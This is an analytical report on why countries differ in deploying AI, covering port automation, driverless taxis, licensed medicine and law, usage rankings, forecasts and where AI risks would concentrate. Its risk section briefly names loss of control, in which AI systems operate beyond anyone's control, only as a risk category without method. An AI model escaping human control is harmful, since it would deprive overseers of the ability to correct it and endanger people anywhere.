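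Other ports automated much earlier. Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993. Its dockworkers struck for 24 hours over two new automated terminals in January 2016, and later that year got a job guarantee until 2020, by which time the terminals had long been running. Qingdao and Shanghai, where dockworkers have no independent union, opened automated terminals in 2017. Singapore, whose union federation is allied with the governing party, is moving its entire container port to a new automated site. On the US West Coast, a separate union gave employers the right to automate in 2008 in return for better benefits, and three terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated.

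A union can delay automation for years, but the loss from the delay may be small. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey found that automating port terminals cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but also reduced productivity by 7 to 15 per cent. The saving is large only where wages are high. Because the advantage is so small, dock automation is far easier to block than solar panels with batteries were in Pakistan.

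### Driverless taxis

A driverless-taxi company neither employs nor needs existing drivers, so it has nothing to offer them. Drivers therefore turn to whoever grants permits, and whether they succeed depends on which authority that is.

| | Who objected | Who decided | Result | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco area | City officials, drivers' unions | State regulators | Paid rides at all hours approved in August 2023 | about 1,000 (November 2025) |
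| Wuhan | A taxi company | City government | Paid rides from August 2022 | over 400 (mid-2024) |
| Abu Dhabi | No organised group | National and city governments | Paid rides with no staff in the car from November 2025 | about 100 (late 2025) |
| New York | Taxi drivers, transport unions | State legislature, city | Tests with a specialist at the wheel | up to 8 (2025) |
| Boston | Teamsters, some councillors | State and city | Mapping by human drivers | none (2025) |

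Local drivers have less influence when a more distant government, such as a state, makes the rules. California has strong unions, yet Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has its largest fleet there. San Francisco's officials complained that the cars blocked fire engines, but the city had no power over permits. The Teamsters, the drivers' union, persuaded the legislature to pass bills requiring a human in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles at all.

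New York law required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because the legislature wouldn't support it. Many of the city's taxi owners had borrowed heavily to buy permits that once sold for over $1 million, so they stood to lose capital as well as wages. Weather doesn't explain New York's ban, though it may partly explain why Waymo began in Phoenix instead of a snowy city.

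Taxi drivers in Wuhan and the Gulf are numerous but have little influence on the state. In 2024 a Wuhan taxi company asked the city to limit driverless cars, complaining that they took work from ordinary drivers. Baidu, the Chinese internet company that runs the cars, was charging 4 to 16 yuan for a ten-kilometre trip that cost 18 to 30 yuan by taxi. The city let the fleet grow. In the Gulf most taxi drivers are migrants who can't vote or form a union. Dubai's government wants a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030, and it owns most of the city's largest taxi company, so the incumbent there is also adopting the technology.

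One sign of whether an objection is about income or safety is whether it changes with the safety record. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and left Waymo's alone, as a regulator concerned with safety would. Waymo's researchers later reported 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. New York's drivers kept objecting just as strongly as such figures came in, and their objection was mainly about income.

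Boston is a more mixed case. Councillors there proposed a study of the effects on safety and jobs, and a requirement for a human safety operator in every car until the study was finished. An operator might prevent some accidents but costs about as much as a driver, so the requirement would remove the reason to run the service. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs.

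South Korea shows how much it matters whether workers look to their employer or to the state for protection. The country leads the world in factory robots, yet in 2020 its parliament, after fierce protests by taxi drivers, passed a law that ended Tada, a popular van-hailing service with about 1,500 vehicles. Seoul's night-time driverless-taxi trial began in 2024 with three cars, each with a safety driver. Korean carmakers can compensate their workers, but only the state can protect a taxi owner's licence. The incumbent hypothesis predicts that a country's rank will change in this way from one technology to another, and Korea's income can't explain the change.

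### Licences as ready-made barriers

About a fifth of workers in the United States and the European Union need a licence for their job. A licence protects customers who can't judge quality. It also keeps out competitors, and in the United States members of the profession often sit on the board that enforces it.

Licensing's two purposes, protecting customers and protecting practitioners from competition, conflicted in a case about teeth whitening. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered shops and salons to stop offering the service. The US Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015, noting that most of the complaints behind the orders were about low prices and few mentioned harm to customers.

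Unlike taxi drivers or dockworkers, licensed professions can keep out a new technology without doing anything, because the law already forbids it. A company has to persuade someone to make an exception. Most countries are in this position with medical and legal AI, so the countries that have made exceptions are the most informative.

### Medicine

AI can already make some diagnoses alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor reading them. In 2021 the World Health Organization said that software could replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. Both tasks are narrow and have a clear right answer. They also find patients for doctors to treat, so automating them creates work for doctors as well as taking it away.

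Prescribing is more contentious. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor involved in each decision. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers and stimulants. Doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Utah could move quickly because in 2024 it had set up an office that can suspend rules for an AI company under an agreement, so Doctronic didn't have to win a vote against the doctors.

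The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' lobby, warned that AI without physicians' input endangered patients. The risk is real, since a doctor renewing a prescription might notice a side effect. But the AMA also campaigns every year against letting nurses and pharmacists treat patients unsupervised, even though research generally finds that nurse practitioners in primary care get results similar to doctors'. Its objection to AI is probably about both safety and income.

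Illinois took the opposite course in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy. Social workers had lobbied for the law, but there were also reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves. The ban makes no exception for systems that perform well in trials. Earlier that year, a Dartmouth College trial of a staff-monitored therapy chatbot found that symptoms fell by about half on average among participants with depression. A law concerned only with safety would have included a way to allow a product with such evidence, so protecting therapists' income seems to have influenced how it was written.

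South Korean doctors delayed even remote consultations with human doctors. The government first proposed a law to allow them in 2010, but parliament passed one only in December 2025, after an emergency exception during the pandemic had shown that remote care worked. The doctors' association warned of misdiagnosis and feared that Seoul's big hospitals would take patients from neighbourhood clinics. The final law largely reserves remote care for those clinics, which protects their income but does little to prevent misdiagnosis.

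China's doctors mostly work for state hospitals and have little independent power, yet national rules from 2022 forbid AI to stand in for a doctor online, and Hunan province repeated the ban on automatic prescriptions in 2025. Lobbying by doctors can't be the main cause of these rules, and a likelier one is that officials would be blamed for a harmful prescription. Saudi Arabia tried a bolder approach in 2025 with a clinic where a Chinese company's AI diagnosed patients and proposed treatment, though a human doctor still reviewed each case.

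### Countries with few doctors

Weak professions do not seem to be enough for fast deployment, since poor countries have few doctors to object to AI but are not ahead. The closest test is a randomised trial of 275 people in Rwanda, in which software checked patients' eyes for diabetic damage. Of the patients who needed a specialist, 52 per cent went to one when the software gave the result on the spot, compared with 40 per cent when they waited days for a human reader. The software helped, but the patients still needed a specialist to treat them.

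A larger study in Nairobi, Kenya, by OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, covered 39,849 visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant that flagged possible mistakes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. The assistant advised clinicians rather than replacing them, even though Kenya has few doctors.

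Neither country has a medical lobby like the AMA, and the software was available, but they lacked the money, equipment and staff to act on a diagnosis. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda, so the pace of deployment depends heavily on donors. A lack of money also held back solar power in rural Africa.

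### Law

Legal advice is a cleaner comparison than medicine, because it needs no equipment and rich countries regulate it very differently. In most American states only a lawyer may give advice on a particular person's case. Anyone may do so in England and Wales, where only certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit, require authorisation.

In 2023 the American company DoNotPay planned to have AI coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court, but dropped the plan after state bar officials warned its founder that he could be prosecuted. The fear of bad advice was justified, since the Federal Trade Commission later found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and made it pay $193,000. But the bar officials acted before anyone had evidence either way. In 2014 the legal scholars Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca surveyed American officials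 who enforce the rules against practicing law without a license, and most could not recall a recent case of serious harm to the public. The rules appear to protect lawyers' income at least as much as they protect clients.

In 2025 the regulator of English solicitors authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Lawyers remain answerable for what the system does, and the regulator does not allow it to propose case law because AI tools tend to invent references.

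German lawyers tried to stop a much simpler program, which assembled contracts from a customer's answers to a questionnaire. Hamburg's bar association sued, and a court in Cologne banned the product in 2019. Germany's highest civil court allowed it in 2021, reasoning that filling in a standard form isn't advice on an individual case. The bar delayed the program by about two years at most, and the ruling gives it no protection against later programs unless they give individual advice.

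Within the United States, Utah again moved first, with a 2020 trial that let companies other than law firms offer legal services under supervision. Arizona let non-lawyers own law firms from 2021, and the accounting firm KPMG opened one there in 2025. Utah's government was willing to overrule both doctors and lawyers, though neither profession is obviously weaker there than in other states. That willingness also affects how fast automation spreads, and the size of a profession doesn't measure it.

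### Professions that adopt AI themselves

Doctors and lawyers have adopted AI quickly when they keep control of it. The tools save them time on paperwork, and they still sign off on the work and get paid for it. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using AI at work rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024. Kaiser Permanente, a large American hospital group, offered all its doctors software that writes up consultations in 2024. The international law firm Allen & Overy gave 3,500 lawyers an AI assistant in early 2023, months after ChatGPT's release.

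Hospitals can also automate more with the profession's consent when staff are scarce. Sweden, which is short of radiologists, normally has two of them read every breast scan. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans so that most needed only one reader. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. Sweden's ageing population and shortage of skilled people gave it the same reason to automate as the car factories in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, and the radiologists lost no income.

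These incumbents can gain only so much from AI while a person still has to sign. If a doctor spends ten minutes on a prescription renewal and would need two to check an AI's proposal, the doctor can handle at most five times as many renewals, however good the AI becomes. A doctor who approves proposals without reading them can exceed that limit, but the signature then no longer provides the protection it was meant to give.

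## Which countries use AI most now, and which will deploy advanced AI fastest?

Data on AI use measure activities open to anyone with a phone, such as asking a chatbot about a prescription. They don't show whether AI is allowed to renew the prescription, and in most countries only a doctor can. These data are still the widest comparison of countries available, and they show where people already have the devices, connections and habits that deployment needs.

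### The ranking in mid-2026

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people (15 to 64) used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The later ones come from press reports on the next edition: the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and, for France, Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (2026).

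| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States (21st) | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Richer countries | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Poorer countries | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

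The UAE's second-quarter figure is 73.3 per cent, according to RYT9 and *مايكروسوفت* (2026), from the Emirati newspaper الاتحاد. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, gives 70.1 per cent, but Microsoft's table shows that as the first-quarter figure. 凤凰网 seems to have paired that older number with Singapore's new one.

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries as widening. It grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but the ratio hardly changed. People in richer countries were 1.75 times as likely as people in poorer countries to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026.

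### From Windows computers to a national share

Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain where these numbers come from. Microsoft can see which Windows users visit ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and other AI services, provided that they have agreed to share usage data. It leaves out anyone who uses the computer for less than 90 minutes a month, and then calculates:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile factor

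The mobile factor comes from each country's ratio of phone to computer traffic across the whole internet. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's Windows users visit an AI site and the computer factor is 0.8. The share using AI on a computer is then 32 per cent. If phones carry as much traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that another 32 per cent use AI on a phone. It then subtracts the people it expects to do both, which is 32 per cent of 32 per cent, and gets about 54 per cent.

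That last step treats phone use and computer use as unrelated. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other. They expect this to cause a slight overestimate, but it could be larger. If exactly the same people used AI on both devices, the true share in the example would be 32 per cent. The ranking of countries is therefore more reliable than the estimated shares.

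Where few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average. If the world average were 30 per cent, a country with a raw figure of 50 per cent and half the usual rate of sharing would come out at 40 per cent. This could explain why Microsoft ranks Denmark 22nd in early 2026, at 31.2 per cent, while a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, put it first in the EU, at about 48 per cent.

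Many African countries have no AI-use estimate of their own. Microsoft has enough data for separate estimates in 111 of its 147 economies and gives the others a regional average, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also notes. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria, Ghana and Mali, all have the same estimate of 10.1 per cent, so these figures can't be used to test whether Ghana's rules or Nigeria's banks affected AI use.

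Microsoft receives little data from China, and its published list of AI services leaves out Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese chatbots. It put AI use in China at 15.4 per cent in the first half of 2025, while China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI that June, or 36.5 per cent of the population. The survey probably counts casual users generously, but China's real position is still likely to be well above the one Microsoft gives it.

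### Other counts, and what firms do

A method that doesn't depend on Windows gives a similar result for Singapore. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) measures visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as a share of the whole population. Singapore's share rose from 36 per cent in January 2025 to 63 per cent in January 2026, while the average across the countries covered, mostly rich ones, rose from 18 to 28 per cent. The measure leaves out AI that companies build into their own software, which is the kind of use closest to deployment.

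In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an index that divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. The ratio was 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore, 3.6 for the United States, about 0.25 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Israel ranks only 13th in Microsoft's ranking for early 2026. Many of Claude's users are programmers, so Anthropic's index is probably a better guide than Microsoft's to who will use software agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and their co-authors reported in 2025 that ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower base.

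Data on firms are a closer measure of deployment than data on individual users, and they rank countries differently. Microsoft put the share of AI users in late 2025 at 28.7 per cent in Denmark and 28.5 per cent in Poland, but Eurostat found that 42 per cent of Danish firms with ten or more employees used AI that year, against about 8 per cent of Polish ones. France, fourth in the world in Microsoft's ranking, was below the EU average of 20 per cent in Eurostat's data. The average for OECD member countries was also about a fifth. Even these figures overstate deployment, because a firm counts as using AI if it has one AI tool in one department.

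In Singapore, individuals have adopted AI faster than employers. The government found that 62.5 per cent of larger firms used AI in 2024, but only 14.5 per cent of small and medium-sized ones did. In a Microsoft survey, only 24 per cent of Singapore's AI users thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, slightly below the world average, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026).

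### How much does income explain?

Income explains much of the difference in AI use between countries. Misra and colleagues rank countries by GDP per head and by AI use and find a correlation of 0.83 between the rankings, so income rank accounts for about 69 per cent of the variation in AI-use rank. Much of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from differences in internet access. In early 2026, people in richer countries were 79 per cent more likely to use AI. Among people with an internet connection, the difference was about 30 per cent.

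Misra and colleagues report that in 15 countries with poor internet coverage, 23 per cent of people with internet access used AI, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. In Pakistan, a third did. These figures may be too high, because the estimate starts from people who own a Windows computer, who are unlikely to be typical of internet users in a poor country.

Income explains much less among rich countries. Seven had a GDP per head between $32,000 and $34,000 in Misra and colleagues' data:

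| | GDP per head | AI use, first half of 2025 | AI use, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | $33,509 | 39.7% | 44.2% |
| Taiwan | $32,442 | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| South Korea | $33,121 | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| Slovenia | $32,610 | 24.6% | 29.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | $32,094 | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| Kuwait | $33,730 | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| Japan | $33,767 | 16.7% | 22.5% |

Spain had more than twice Japan's share at the same income. Weak incumbents don't explain this order. Spain has old, well-organised professions, and Kuwait is near the bottom even though its workforce is mostly foreign and has little political influence.

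The other explanations do little better. A young, foreign workforce might explain high AI use in the UAE, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreign, but Kuwait and Qatar have similar workforces and their rates were 21.1 and 41.8 per cent when the UAE's was 70.1. English may help, since Singapore, Ireland and New Zealand rank high, and Jamaica and South Africa are well above other countries with similar incomes. But Norway, France and Spain rank just as high, and English is not their main language. Trust seems to matter least. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 77 per cent of people in Thailand thought AI products did more good than harm, against 36 per cent in the Netherlands, yet the Dutch use AI more than three times as much.

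How well a model handles the local language probably does matter. Microsoft links South Korea's surge to the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models, and says models have also improved in Japanese. South Korea has also become the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, according to The Decoder.

The usual explanation for the UAE's and Singapore's lead is an active government. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, and Singapore has had a national AI strategy since 2019 and pays adults to retrain. Microsoft attributes the leading countries' success to early investment in infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. But it doesn't measure that investment for the countries that did badly, and Germany and the United States also invested early. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to praise the UAE, since it has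 committed $15.2 billion to the country. Government support is a plausible cause of the UAE's lead over its neighbours, but nobody has isolated its effect.

### Why the ranking hardly tests the incumbent hypothesis

People don't need permission to use a chatbot, so a country with powerful incumbents can still rank high in AI use. In South Korea, taxi drivers ended a popular van-hailing service and doctors delayed remote consultations for fifteen years. Yet the country's AI use rose from 25.9 to 40.6 per cent in about a year, one of the largest gains anywhere.

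Governments and AI companies can still block access. China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, Russia or Iran. Elsewhere such barriers have been brief. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023, and by early 2026 Italy had about the same share of users as Poland and Germany. The ranking is therefore evidence about access, income and interest, but it provides almost no evidence about whether incumbents will slow the deployment of advanced AI.

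### Computing power and electricity

Deploying AI takes more than consent, as clinics in Rwanda and Kenya found. Systems that work on their own for hours need far more computing power than a chatbot, and that power is concentrated in a few countries. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that the United States and China hosted 86 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. The research group Epoch AI put the American share of specialised clusters for training and running AI at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. Researchers at Oxford found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

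Most of the countries with the heaviest AI use rent computing power from abroad, so a small domestic supply is rarely a serious obstacle. Electricity demand becomes large when agents are common. Google measured a typical text question to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. If an agent working all day used 1,000 watt-hours, as much as about 4,000 such questions, four million workers in Singapore with one agent each would need an average of about 170 megawatts, roughly an eighth of the country's existing data centre capacity. Sixty million Nigerian workers with one agent each would need 2,500 megawatts, while Nigeria's grid often delivers only 4,000 to 5,000 for the whole country. Nigerians could buy the service from abroad, but they would have to pay in foreign currency.

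The leading countries face different shortages. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but American export controls limit its supply of the best chips. American companies have the chips but often wait years for a grid connection. The UAE has money and energy, and it is working with American partners on a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for five gigawatts. The campus needs American export licences for its chips, so Washington has some control over how fast the UAE can move.

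### Skills, records and wages

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain from a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in almost every industry, by spreading it widely rather than by inventing it. He argues that this takes many ordinary engineers, along with standards and schools that connect research to workshops. Germany led in chemistry before the First World War, but America trained far more mechanical engineers and spread machine production through more industries. Ding thinks people overrate China, which by his calculation had an average rank of about 14th on measures of innovation but about 47th on measures of diffusion.

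His argument supports the income-and-skills explanation more than the incumbent one, and it favours the United States. There are two objections. First, China has spread solar panels and factory robots faster than its place in such indices would suggest, and in 2025 its government set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Second, AI might supply some of the skill needed to adopt it, since an agent can install software and explain it to staff. A small firm with no engineer could then adopt AI without first building up the expertise that factories took decades to develop for electric motors. Skill would matter less, but someone would still have to notice when the agent is wrong.

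Agents also need records they can read. Denmark has given every resident a personal number since 1968, and its tax, health and benefit records all use it. Germany only began introducing electronic patient records nationwide in 2025. Many poor countries keep land titles, court files and patient notes on paper.

How much an employer saves by using AI depends on wages. Suppose an agent does a job for $10 that takes a clerk five hours. An employer in a rich country who pays clerks $30 an hour saves $140, while one in a poor country who pays $1.50 an hour loses $2.50. If the agent's price falls to $1, the savings are $149 and $6.50, but the poor country's employer still saves too little to pay for new computers, training and a reorganised office. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports Microsoft's view that the open-weight model DeepSeek is lowering the cost of entry. Cheaper models still leave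 the saving small where wages are low.

### A forecast by type of country

Countries should rank differently for each use of AI, because different people can refuse each use. The table gives the likely order by the end of 2028. The examples are the UAE and Singapore for small sponsoring states; Germany, France, Japan and South Korea for rich countries with strong professions; and Rwanda and Zambia for poor countries with few professionals.

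| | Software agents | Licensed services | Machines in the physical world | State use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rich states with a sponsoring government | Early | First, mainly the Gulf | Early, in small numbers | First |
| United States | First | Early in a few states | Early on roads, late at docks | Uneven |
| China | Behind the United States | Late | First in total numbers | Early |
| Rich countries with strong professions | A year or two behind | Last among rich countries | Early in factories, late on roads | Late |
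| Poor countries with few professionals | Late, except exporters | Widespread but informal | Last, with exceptions | Late, with exceptions |

#### Software agents

Employers don't need a licence to use AI agents for invoices, code or customer emails, so deployment in this work should depend more on wages, records and staff who can supervise the agents than on the licensed professions. The United States has high wages and the leading suppliers. Denmark and Singapore should match its deployment per worker because their offices are already digital. Denmark is also one of the most unionised countries in the world, and its firms lead Europe in AI use, which is a good sign that unions don't keep ordinary office software out.

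Germany, France and Japan will probably follow a year or two later, mostly because of paper records and cautious small firms. German works councils, which represent employees, also have a say over software that can monitor staff. Japan could move faster than expected. It ranks only 48th in AI use, but its developers uploaded 129 per cent more code changes to the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 78 per cent more worldwide.

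Chinese firms pay office workers less and have usually spent little on software, so they have less reason to adopt agents, though the government's target encourages them to. Among poorer countries, India and the Philippines will be early in one industry, running call centres and back offices for foreign companies, because those customers will demand the savings.

#### Licensed services

In the UAE, a health authority can exempt AI from licensing rules by decree, and most doctors are foreigners with little influence over the authority. In the United States, each state sets its own rules, so Utah allows automatic prescription renewals while Illinois has banned AI therapy. The United States will therefore have some of the most permissive rules and some of the strictest.

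China's medical profession is politically weak, but officials don't want to be blamed for a bad prescription, so AI there will give advice far more often than it makes decisions. Governments in Germany, France, Japan and South Korea hesitate to overrule doctors and lawyers. In poor countries, people will ask chatbots for medical and legal advice because they have nobody else to ask. This will spread quickly and mostly outside the law, but it won't give people the drugs or lawyers the chatbots recommend.

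#### Machines in the physical world

China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and makes many of them itself. Its city governments can open their streets to driverless taxis even when taxi drivers object. Gulf cities may have more driverless taxis per resident than any Chinese city, but their fleets will be small. Germany, Japan and South Korea will keep buying robots because their workforces are ageing, and their taxi drivers will keep asking for protection.

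Poor countries are usually the last to adopt new machines because their labour is cheap and few people can repair them. But they can be first when a machine replaces almost nothing and one public buyer wants it. The American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in 2016, years before such services were common in rich countries. Rwanda's roads were slow, few other aircraft used its airspace, and its government was willing to pay.

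#### State use

A government that uses AI in its own offices is the incumbent, the regulator and the customer at once. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers whom nobody can remove have little to fear from a new technology and adopt it. The UAE fits this model well. In 2025, Abu Dhabi announced a plan to spend 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, and automate all of its government processes by 2027. China fits less well, because the Communist Party is secure but wants to control AI models' output. Its local governments are still moving fast. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" in February 2025 to handle documents and requests.

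American agencies have the best suppliers, but courts, public-sector unions and changes of government will make their progress uneven. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines, so an official will stay involved in most cases.

Some poorer states will deploy advanced AI earlier than their incomes suggest. In September 2025 Ukraine added an AI agent to its government services app that can issue an income certificate on request, although Microsoft puts Ukraine's AI use at only 9.4 per cent. Ukraine had a good digital identity system and was fighting a war that made slow administration more harmful. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, foreign threats lead rulers to modernise. The same month, Albania named an AI system "minister" for public procurement, though it is unclear how much authority the system has.

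#### What would prove the forecasts wrong

| Forecast for the end of 2028 | Confidence | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of firms gives agents whole tasks in the United States and Denmark than in Germany, France or Japan | 70% | Official business surveys put any of those three ahead of the United States or Denmark |
| Chinese firms use agents less than American firms | 60% | Comparable surveys show an equal or larger share in China |
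| A Gulf or American state lets AI write new prescriptions for common illnesses without a doctor's approval, and Germany, France, Japan and South Korea don't | 60% | No Gulf or American state does so, or one of the four does |
| China still forbids AI to replace a doctor online | 70% | National rules drop the ban |
| China installs the most industrial robots and has the most driverless taxis | 65% | Another country leads in either |
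| No city in Germany, Japan or South Korea has as many driverless taxis as Abu Dhabi | 65% | One does |
| The UAE lets AI make final decisions in more public services than any EU government | 70% | Abu Dhabi still has officials approve most cases, or an EU government automates more services |
| No low-income country runs AI without a human professional in clinics or courts nationwide on its own budget | 80% | One does |

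Germany, Japan and South Korea are the hardest test of the incumbent hypothesis, because they have money, engineers, electricity and plenty of robots. If they are slow only where drivers, doctors or lawyers can refuse AI, incumbents are the most likely reason. If they are equally slow with software agents, which need no licence, the reason is more likely to be paper records, cautious management or the shortage of ordinary skills that Ding describes.

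## Would the riskiest uses of AI gather in the fastest countries?

Countries whose incumbents are few, or have little influence on the state, will probably bear most of the danger from everyday AI accidents and from the abuse of state power. Gulf cities, for example, may let AI write prescriptions years before Berlin or Tokyo, and would then be the first to find out what goes wrong. The dangers from crime and from AI systems that escape human control should mostly not be concentrated in these countries.

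### Four risks and three places

An accident in ordinary use is a harm that nobody intended, such as one caused by a chatbot getting a dose wrong. Deliberate misuse means using AI to do harm, such as by running a scam or breaking into a hospital's computers. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Concentration of power means a small group uses AI to rule a country or dominate an economy without needing other people's consent.

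Each risk depends to a different degree on where people deploy AI, where companies build it and where the victims are:

| Risk | Where AI is deployed | Where AI is built | Where the harm lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Matters most | Matters through the developer's testing | Mostly the same country |
| Misuse | Matters a little | Matters through the model's safeguards | Wherever the victims are |
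| Loss of control | Matters later | Matters most at first | Anywhere |
| Concentration of power | Matters most for governments | Matters most for companies | The same country first |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It cautions that risks may therefore take different forms in different places, which is a weaker claim than that the heaviest users face the most danger. The report has sections on accidents, misuse and loss of control but none on concentration of power, for which the evidence is thinner.

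### What a delay buys

If taxi drivers delay driverless cars for five years to protect their income, that also gives regulators five years to write rules and engineers five years to fix faults. Places without such opposition get the cars sooner and so encounter the faults first.

This has happened at least once. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, but they listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing causes. Waymo tested under the same rules in those years without killing anyone, so the harm came from lax rules combined with a careless company.

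A delay protects people only if the early version of a technology is worse than what it replaces. Suppose a city's taxis drive ten million miles a year, and human drivers cause 5 serious crashes over that distance. The table gives serious crashes over five years:

| | Driverless cars improve from 9 crashes a year to 7, 5, 3 and 1 | Driverless cars cause 1 crash a year from the start |
|---|---|---|
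| City that switches at once | 25 | 5 |
| City that switches in the fifth year | 21 | 21 |

If the cars are unsafe at first and improve by driving in another city, waiting prevents 4 crashes. If they are safe from the start, waiting causes 16 extra crashes. Waymo's cars seem closer to the second case, since they crash far less often than human drivers.

### Ships and their flags

Shipping is a long-running test of whether risky activity gathers where rules are loose. A ship is subject to the safety and labour law of the state whose flag it flies, and many owners register their ships in states they have no other connection with, such as Panama or Liberia. Critics call these registries flags of convenience, while owners prefer the term open registers.

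The main attraction is cheap labour. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020* puts operating costs 12 to 27 per cent lower than under traditional flags, mostly because crews get less in pay and benefits. According to the history *Second Registers*, seafarers' unions in the older maritime countries protested, usually with little effect. Several of those countries then opened looser registers of their own. Norway's, created in 1987, let owners hire foreign crews at foreign wages.

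*Flag states and safety* (2002), which used the Lloyd's casualty database for 1997 to 1999, found that ships under flags of convenience had a worse accident record than ships on national or second registers. Records varied widely among these open registers, and the newest, fastest-growing ones were the most likely to have poor records. Part of the difference may come from who chose these flags. Owners from traditional maritime countries tended to move their better ships to open registers, while owners based in open-registry countries tended to move their worse ones.

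The gap has since closed or nearly closed. The International Chamber of Shipping says that whether a ship flies a traditional flag or uses an open register no longer indicates its quality, and credits audits of flag states and inspections of foreign ships in port. The Chamber represents shipowners, who like open registers, but independent estimates are consistent with its view. In 2020 the expected cost of accidents, relative to tonnage, was among the highest under traditional flags. Open registers had the largest total cost, but they also have most of the world's ships.

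The safety gap closed while crews on open registers remained cheaper, so the danger of loose registers could be separated from the lower wages that the unions were fighting. For a time, the riskiest shipping did concentrate under the laxest flags, but other countries suffered much of the damage. The Erika, which flew Malta's flag, broke up off Brittany in 1999, and its oil washed up on French beaches.

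### Factories that moved, and most that didn't

A pollution haven is a country whose lax rules attract dirty industry. Lead recycling in Mexico is a clear example. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by 90 percent, while Mexico left its own unchanged. The economists Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico for recycling then rose sharply. Low birth weight also became more common within two miles of the Mexican recycling plants, relative to areas slightly farther away.

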